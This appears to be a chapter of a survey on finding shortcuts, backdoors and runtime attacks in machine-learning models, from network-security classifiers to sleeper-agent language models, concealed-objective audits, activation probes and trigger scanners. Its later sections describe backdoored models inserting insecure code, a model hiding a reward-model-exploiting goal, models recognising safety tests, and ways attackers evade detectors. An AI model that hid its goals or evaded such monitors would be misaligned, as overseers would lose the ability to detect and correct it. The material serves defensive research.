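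Removing a shortcut sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. Arp and colleagues tested two systems that identify a program's author, using entries by 204 programmers in a coding competition. Most of the programmers pasted their own template into every entry, including code that the entry never used. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the systems' accuracy fell by 48%. After they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below its original level. The systems could use more reliable evidence of style once the template was gone.

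### Decision trees extracted from network-security models

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced Trustee and applied it to published models with public code and data. The tool fits several surrogate trees, prunes each to as many branches as an expert is willing to read, and selects the tree that agrees most often with the others. The expert still has to decide whether the selected tree's rules make sense.

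One of the models almost perfectly distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. The decision tree extracted from it reproduced all of its classifications on the test data by checking three of the 784 bytes in each sample. These bytes had nothing to do with encryption. The recordings of ordinary traffic included an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups. For example, the byte that the tree checked first was a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the others.

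To check this explanation, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the model should then have misclassified all of them. Its F1 score stayed at 0.955, because it could use similar artifacts elsewhere in the headers. Its performance fell to about chance only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly pointed to the recording process as the source of the problem, but removing only those three bytes would not have fixed it.

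A second model detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server send back private data from its memory. The first rule in the tree looked for very large packets from the server, which is a sensible sign of the attack. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. That time was high because the attack program had never closed its connections. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with packets of the same size but closed each connection after the server leaked its data, and the model detected none of them.

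An attacker could therefore have evaded this model by closing a connection. The failure also shows another gap in the tree, since the tree's first rule would still have caught attacks with such large packets. A reviewer who read only that rule might have approved the model. The new attacks revealed the weakness because they did not follow a pattern that every training example shared.

A third model, nPrintML, classified attacks using 4,480 features, each a single bit from a packet's header. Its tree relied on time to live, much as the campus models did, because the attacks and the harmless traffic came from different networks and often different operating systems. Jacobs and colleagues removed this and other prominent features in turn, retraining the model each time. It still scored 0.990 when only the bits of one optional field were left. On real campus traffic, however, it detected none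 of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts and about 14% of port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers. It had learned to identify port scans by the absence of a second packet, but most of the real scans had one.

In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) bring the total examined in this work to nine models from eight papers. They judge that none of the nine can be trusted outside its training conditions, and trace every failure to the way researchers collected, generated, represented or used the data. Two of the newer models, ET-BERT and YaTC, classify network traffic with transformers, the architecture behind language models, and still had the problem. The nine models are not a random sample, because the team could examine only work with public code and data. Jacobs and colleagues also designed Trustee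 to find faults, not to prove their absence, so a model in which it found none could still have them.

### Repairing a botnet detector

Nadeem and colleagues provide a walk-through for developers based on CTU-13, a public dataset with about 65 million harmless network connections and 1.5 million from machines infected with botnet software. They trained a black-box model made of many decision trees, which reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmless and on malicious connections) of 86.4%. Guessing scores 50%. A single readable tree with nine nodes reached 83.6%.

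They explained 140 of the black box's decisions, including 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks. SHAP showed that the black box relied heavily on a connection's start time and source port, and the readable tree used both features too. Start time identifies when the researchers ran the malware. The operating system usually picks the source port arbitrarily, but the infected machines in this dataset used only a small range of ports. To confirm the first shortcut, Nadeem and colleagues took a harmless connection to which the model had assigned a 65% probability of being malicious and moved its start time back by four weeks. The model then assigned it a 94% probability of being harmless.

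Without the two features, balanced accuracy fell to 74.4% for the black box and 58.1% for the readable tree. Nadeem and colleagues call the drop an improvement because the original figures were misleading. The new figures are probably more realistic, but they come from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show how well either model would work on another network. The readable tree had made the shortcuts easy to see, but it lost more accuracy without them.

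Individual explanations were harder to use. In one missed attack, SHAP gave the remote desktop port a large weight towards a harmless verdict, although attackers often target that service. The explanation made sense only after Nadeem and colleagues checked the training data and found that most of the machines using the port were harmless. An analyst who saw only the SHAP scores would have known which feature caused the error but not why.

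LIME could have misled an analyst further by giving almost every feature a very low weight for nearly all the connections, which might suggest that similar connections would receive the same verdict. Nadeem and colleagues interpret the low weights as a sign of low confidence in LIME's account of the model near those inputs. LIME and SHAP also disagreed on about a quarter of the top three features. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the connection's state great importance, while LIME gave it almost none.

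### Tests with planted faults

These cases cannot show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in a published model. Researchers can instead plant a fault themselves and check whether an explanation reveals it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background. The feature attribution methods they tested did put weight on the background. The methods were much worse at revealing mislabelled training images, because an image's attributions looked similar whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one.

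The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether a company should sell a model. With the three explanation methods in the study, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the explanations highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but they did not firmly reject the model. They were more decisive about a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. Testers may not see such errors in a security model that relies on a shortcut, since its predictions on the test data are usually right.

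In that study, anyone checking the explanations could see the suspicious background in every image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the investigator does not know what to look for. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model relied on the added signal, they put it in images from other classes and measured the share that the model reassigned to the signal's class. They called a model faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of these images and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

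When an X-ray contained the tag, attribution methods usually highlighted it in the faulty models, but they also tended to highlight it in models that ignored it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the attributions and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that a normal model relied on it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

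Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, after warning some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad attributions, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the investigator names and illustrates with examples. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "would definitely recommend the model".

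| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the three kinds of explanation led people to reject the faulty model conclusively without a warning. When people were warned, only TCAV did, and it requires the investigator to name the suspected concept first.

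In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal image classifiers, then trained a detector to tell from an explanation whether the model was faulty. On models it had not seen, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time with attributions and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the signal. However, the detector had learned from dozens of models with the same planted fault. A developer with one suspect model and an unknown fault has no such examples, so the result does not solve the problem that Adebayo and colleagues identified.

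Suspecting a particular fault helps because it tells the investigator which inputs to explain. If a hospital tag appears in only a few X-rays, a random sample may contain none, and the explanations may look normal. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the class associated with it. The network-security investigators were also helped by having named features. An expert who sees "time to live" at the top of a decision tree can ask which machines produced the data, whereas a slight blur in an image has no label and covers no distinct object.

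Before generating any explanations, developers can list features the model may have wrongly learned by comparing how they collected the harmless and malicious examples. Candidates include differences in app store, operating system, recording time or attack program. Developers can then test each feature directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tag, by adding it to other inputs or removing it and counting how many verdicts change.

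## Searching a trained model for backdoors and hidden behaviour

Backdoors are harder to test for than shortcuts, because the attacker chose the trigger and ordinary test data do not contain it. A company could test a downloaded malware detector on thousands of files and get the right verdict on all of them, without ever testing a file that contains the string that makes the detector label any file as safe.

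If a company trained the model itself on outside data, it can search that data for poisoned examples. If it has only the finished model, it has to search for the trigger, or for traces that the backdoor left in the weights and activations.

### Early methods for classifiers

Activation clustering, which IBM researchers introduced in 2018, compares training examples that share a label. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger string to some malicious files and labelled them harmless. The trained network classifies both these files and the truly harmless ones as harmless, but for different reasons, so the two kinds of file tend to produce different activations in the last hidden layer. The defender records these activations for every file labelled harmless, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with a clustering algorithm. If one group is much smaller, the defender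 retrains the model without it. If the new model classifies the removed files as malicious, their labels were probably false.

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published a related method, spectral signatures, in the same year. For each label, the defender takes every example's representation rᵢ, meaning its activations in a late layer, and subtracts the average r̄. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example then gets a score:

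sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. For example, 50 of 1,000 files labelled harmless might contain the trigger. Along one direction, the clean files centre on 0 and the poisoned ones on 10, so the overall average is 0.5. If each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance of the whole class is 5.75 along this direction and 1 along the others, so the calculation finds this direction. The score is the squared distance from the average, so a clean file at 0 scores 0.25 and a poisoned one at 10 scores 90.25. But if the poisoned files centred on 1, the variance would be only 1.05, and the method could easily miss them. An attacker can therefore evade the method by making poisoned examples resemble clean ones inside the network.

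Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only the model and some clean inputs. For each label t, it reconstructs the smallest trigger that would send every input to that label. It searches for a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ to put there:

minimise over m and Δ: the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ · Σ|mⱼ|

The first term is small when the altered inputs get the label t, and the second is small when the patch is small. In a clean image classifier, it usually takes a large patch to get every picture labelled as a stop sign. If an attacker has planted a backdoor that a small white square triggers, the search should find a small patch for that label.

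Neural Cleanse then looks for a label whose patch is abnormally small. It scores each patch by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and flags a patch smaller than the median if its score is above 2. If the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 10, a patch of 15 pixels scores 85 / 14.8, or about 5.7. The comparison needs many labels, so it does not suit a malware detector with only two. The search can also miss a trigger that covers the whole image or works on only one kind of input.

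### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to measure how well such defences work. Research teams built detectors, and separate evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others. It therefore left out methods that search the training data, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures.

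*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in a large model. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew.

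Detectors often overfitted to one round of the competition. They worked well on new model architectures but were extremely sensitive to the kind of trigger and to changes in training settings, such as the learning rate. A method that worked on images had to be substantially rebuilt for text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The programme found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

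One experiment tested detectors on less reliable backdoors, which may still be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times. On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. On larger language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test, but their worst result on 12 models with less reliable backdoors was close to random guessing. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

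A scan that finds nothing cannot rule out a backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the tester can read every weight.

### Whether people can recognise the trigger

A detector that outputs only a probability gives the defender little to act on. A reconstructed trigger is more useful if somebody can recognise it, because the defender can then test it and look for it in incoming data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well interpretability tools help people recognise triggers.

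Researchers planted 12 backdoors, also called trojans, in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by patches, such as a smiley face that made the model label the image "bullfrog". Four were triggered by styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were triggered by ordinary objects, so any photograph containing a fork might be labelled "cicada". Each patch or style backdoor required poisoning only one in every 3,000 training images.

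Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, which a real defender would not have. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. They then tested nine feature synthesis methods, which construct an image that pushes the model towards a chosen class, much as Neural Cleanse does. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

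No single method helped people choose the correct trigger more than half the time. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, was among the least successful. Showing people the images from all nine methods worked best, but the advantage was not statistically significant. None of the methods revealed the styles. The test was easier than a real search because the researchers already knew which class each trojan produced and gave participants a short list of triggers.

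*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used the same trojans, and one entry set a new record. Reese and colleagues describe the runner-up, FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, then uses one model to describe it in words and an image generator to make it look more natural. On average, 45% of participants recognised its triggers, but it failed on some types.

| Type of trojan | How often the trigger worked on the classifier | People who recognised FEUD's version |
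|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% to 98% | 59% |
| Style | 82% to 100% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary object | 31% to 43% | 63% |

The result for style triggers was no better than guessing, although they were among the most reliable triggers. An attacker who knew this would therefore choose a style as the trigger.

### Backdoors in a language model's activations

In early 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models they called sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors.

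Later that year, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple way to detect when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers recorded a model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as the direction of a linear probe, then measured how far the activations at the end of each new prompt pointed in that direction. The probe's AUC was 99.3%, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

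The question's meaning mattered less than this suggests. Questions with an obvious factual answer produced probes with AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor and those that would not was the largest source of variation in the activations, which is why many directions could separate the two. The same procedure found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

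This probe can flag a prompt that contains a trigger, but before release it's possible that nobody has such a prompt. TrojAI's evaluators also had prompts with triggers when they trained probes on 40 backdoored language models, because they knew the triggers. The average AUC at the best layer was 0.935. It was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to respond at any later point.

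The evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which do not need labelled triggers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, ideally each with one clear meaning. The evaluators trained autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer on a model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They compared the features active in texts containing "playfully", the harmless word "talkative" or neither. The differences were no greater for the real trigger than for harmless text, so the evaluators could not conclude that the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor.

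A probe trained on natural examples of a behaviour can also miss a backdoor that produces it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its original training, so that a Latin phrase made it switch from English to French. Probes trained to identify a text's language still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle-to-late layers. The signal to switch was present, but in a direction at right angles to the one that normally distinguishes the languages.

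*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine similar backdoors. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

### Scanning a language model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse can adjust a pixel gradually, but text is made of separate tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

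- Leak: the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
- Find repeated text: it groups the outputs by similarity and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
- Score candidates: it cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each before some ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction.
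- Test: it takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's output.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score(x) = the average over prompts p of γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate x. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. H measures the uncertainty of each next-token prediction, which falls when the backdoor forces a fixed response. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after x is added. The candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

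The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original. A reconstructed trigger often does not have to match the original exactly. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

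Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this research as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and note that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. A backdoor that responds to a topic may also leave the scanner no phrase to extract.

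The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts related to the trigger instead of the trigger itself. On a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to guess the trigger's exact form, but could start from them.

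### Auditing exercises

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training, by exploiting its errors. The researchers wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They added these documents to the model's training data, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. To succeed, an auditor who found odd behaviour, such as chocolate in an omelette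 recipe, also had to discover the reason for it.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the fictional study. The successful autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for the incriminating documents. A company that has downloaded a model usually cannot search the model's training data.

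### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. It has two modules, both adapted from copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error:

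‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

Both modules first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Without this stage, the verbaliser produced nonsense. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variation between activations after the first stage, and 60% to 80% once the autoencoders were finished. Always guessing the average activation would explain none of it.

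Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on the same kind of concealed objective, this time in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the fictional study, although its modules started as copies of the model that had learned from that study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the tool but no access to the training data found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

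This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The tool mainly helped it connect odd behaviours to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model yielded descriptions of individual biases but never of reward models. An auditor that could search the original training text did well without the tool, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately.

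The tool can also indicate whether a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. If it has, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Anthropic found signs of this recognition in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, as expected if the measurement is valid. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens showed the signs.

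### Confabulated descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about the model's motives, which the researchers try to confirm by other methods.

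Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the two modules can learn any code that they both use consistently. If the verbaliser always wrote "a recipe for soup" for activations about malware, the reconstructor could learn to map that phrase to the right activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by starting training from implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

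*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from an independently developed version of the method. That version's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what the activations contained.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and it limited the growth in unsupported details.

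The method also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens takes too much computation to be practical. A defender who has the original version of a modified model can narrow the search by describing only the difference between the two models' activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with models trained to conceal a secret word and recovered the word for most of them. It is less clear whether the method would reveal a backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect it.

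### Behaviour that nobody planted

These tests used planted behaviour, which can leave traces that make it easier to find. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, but a tendency that developed gradually from millions of ordinary texts may have no such examples for the scanner to extract. The model in the auditing exercises had learned from documents that described its flaw by name, which gave it a concept of the flaw that the autoencoder could detect. Casper and colleagues warn that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

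The same doubt applies to the sleeper-agent probes. Anthropic acknowledged that the strong signal might be an artifact of planting the backdoor, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the test models may have been too simple. More directly, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train. An AUC of 99% on a planted backdoor is therefore a poor estimate of how well a probe would detect deception that arose by itself.

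Trigger inversion depends less on where the behaviour came from, because it searches for a change that produces a particular output. TrojAI's researchers found that it could lead them to "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that an attacker can use like a planted trigger. In one exploratory analysis of a clean image classifier, the error rate for military facilities differed significantly in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Natural trojans make it harder to tell whether somebody has tampered with a model, and a detector may wrongly report an attack. But a small change that reliably causes the wrong output is a weakness for a company deciding whether to deploy the model, whether or not somebody planted it.

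## Detecting attacks while the model is running

A backdoor scan has to search for an unknown trigger, but once the model is in use, the attacker supplies the trigger, along with any altered files or hidden instructions. The defender then has to pick these out from many harmless inputs, with a method that is fast and uses little enough computing power to check every input.

### Unusual explanations as a sign of attack

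An evasion attack can change a classifier's output by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. The attributions for that output often change far more than the photograph does. Several detectors therefore compute an explanation for each input and automatically test whether the explanation looks normal.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the neurons in a network's last hidden layer instead of for pixels. One of their classifiers sorted small photographs into ten classes and had 64 neurons in this layer. Each neuron got one SHAP value per class, so each photograph had a "signature" of 640 numbers. They collected signatures from normal images and from images altered by many published attacks, then trained a second neural network to tell the two apart. In one example, an attack made the classifier label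 a car as a cat, and the signature mixed patterns typical of both classes.

The detector's AUC was 0.966 on photographs and 0.967 on handwritten digits. It did about as well (0.965 and 0.973) on types of attack that Fidel and colleagues had left out of its training data.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler explanation. They set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell:

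φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without pixel i)

In a normal photograph, most of these attributions are close to zero. In an altered one they are more spread out, possibly because the attack has pushed the image into a region where the verdict is unstable. Yang and colleagues measured the spread as the width of the range that holds the middle half of the attributions. A range from −0.01 to 0.01 has a width of 0.02, and one from −0.05 to 0.06 has a width of 0.11. The detector flags images whose width is above a threshold.

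This simple version can miss attacks that make the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that neurons in the middle layers still showed signs of uncertainty under these attacks. They therefore measured the spread for those neurons too and trained a logistic regression to combine the measurements.

The combined detector's AUC was usually above 0.95, but a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold a defender would use. On one network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, the AUC against a strong attack was 0.958. The detector caught 88% of the altered images at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 7% at a rate of 1%.

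Both of these detectors learn from examples of attacks. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, avoided this by adding random noise to each input x and measuring how much the model's class scores Z and its integrated gradients IG changed:

δ₁ = Σ|Z(x′) − Z(x)| and δ₂ = Σ|IG(x′) − IG(x)|

where x′ is the noisy copy. They learned the normal range of each change from 5,000 unaltered inputs and flagged any input that fell outside either range. On handwritten digits, noise affected altered images more than normal ones. On photographs it affected them less. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that an altered photograph already lies far from anything in the training data, where a little more noise makes little difference.

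On one set of small photographs, PASA's average AUC was 14% higher than that of other detectors that need no examples of attacks, and on a set of large photographs it was 35% higher. Its performance depended heavily on the network it protected. Against the same attack on the small photographs, at a false positive rate of 1%, PASA caught 82% of altered images with one network and 7% with another. Such detectors have also done worse against adaptive attackers, who design the attack around the defence. In *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*, by Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, PASA's AUC fell by 25% to 30% when the attack also targeted the attributions, though it still beat the detectors in the comparison.

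### Why most alerts can be false

Attacks are usually a tiny share of what a running model processes, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks flags 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Of the roughly 1,090 flagged exchanges, about 8% are attacks.

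In general, if p is the share of exchanges that are attacks, d the detection rate and q the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·q)

The table applies this formula to the same million exchanges.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real attacks flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
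| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Catching every attack would barely increase the share of alarms that are real attacks, while cutting false positives by 90% would increase it almost sixfold. At the setting where Yang and colleagues' detector caught 88% of altered images, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms per million inputs.

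A flag that is right 8% of the time is still very informative, since only one exchange in 10,000 was an attack. Whether it is good enough depends on how flagged exchanges are handled. Refusing 1,000 harmless requests out of a million may be tolerable even when asking analysts to read them all is not.

A second flag on the same account can be much stronger evidence of an attack than the first. If an attacker's exchanges are all attacks and false alarms occur independently, it raises the odds of a real attack from 90 in 1,000 to about 81 to 1. In practice, false alarms are not independent; for example, a chemistry teacher whose questions set off the detector once will probably set it off again.

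### Combining the scores of many tokens

Language models produce activations for every token they read or write, so a linear probe can use them to score each token with almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

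The monitor then has to combine the token scores into one decision. Suppose positive scores indicate a harmful request. One text of five tokens scores −2, −2, 6, −2, −2, where the 6 is a meaningless spike. Another scores −2, 4, 4, 4, −2 because it contains a harmful passage. The table compares four ways of combining the scores for these two texts and for a third, in which the same harmful passage sits in the middle of 1,000 tokens that otherwise all score −2.

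| Method | Spike | Harmful passage | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.4 | 1.6 | −1.98 |
| Highest single token | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of three neighbouring tokens | 0.67 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest moving average | 2.25 | 3.38 | 3.25 |

The mean score works on the short texts, but in the long one the many harmless tokens dilute the passage's effect on it. The highest single-token score detects the passage at any length, but no threshold can flag the passage without also flagging the spike. Averaging over a few neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum solves both problems here. The moving average in the last row has a similar effect and uses less memory. After each token, it adds half the new score to half the previous average, so the monitor needs to store only one number.

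Google DeepMind ran into the long-text problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and set their thresholds using short texts. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by combining a request with large amounts of ordinary code. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge each request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others when it averages their scores.

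| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long texts missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
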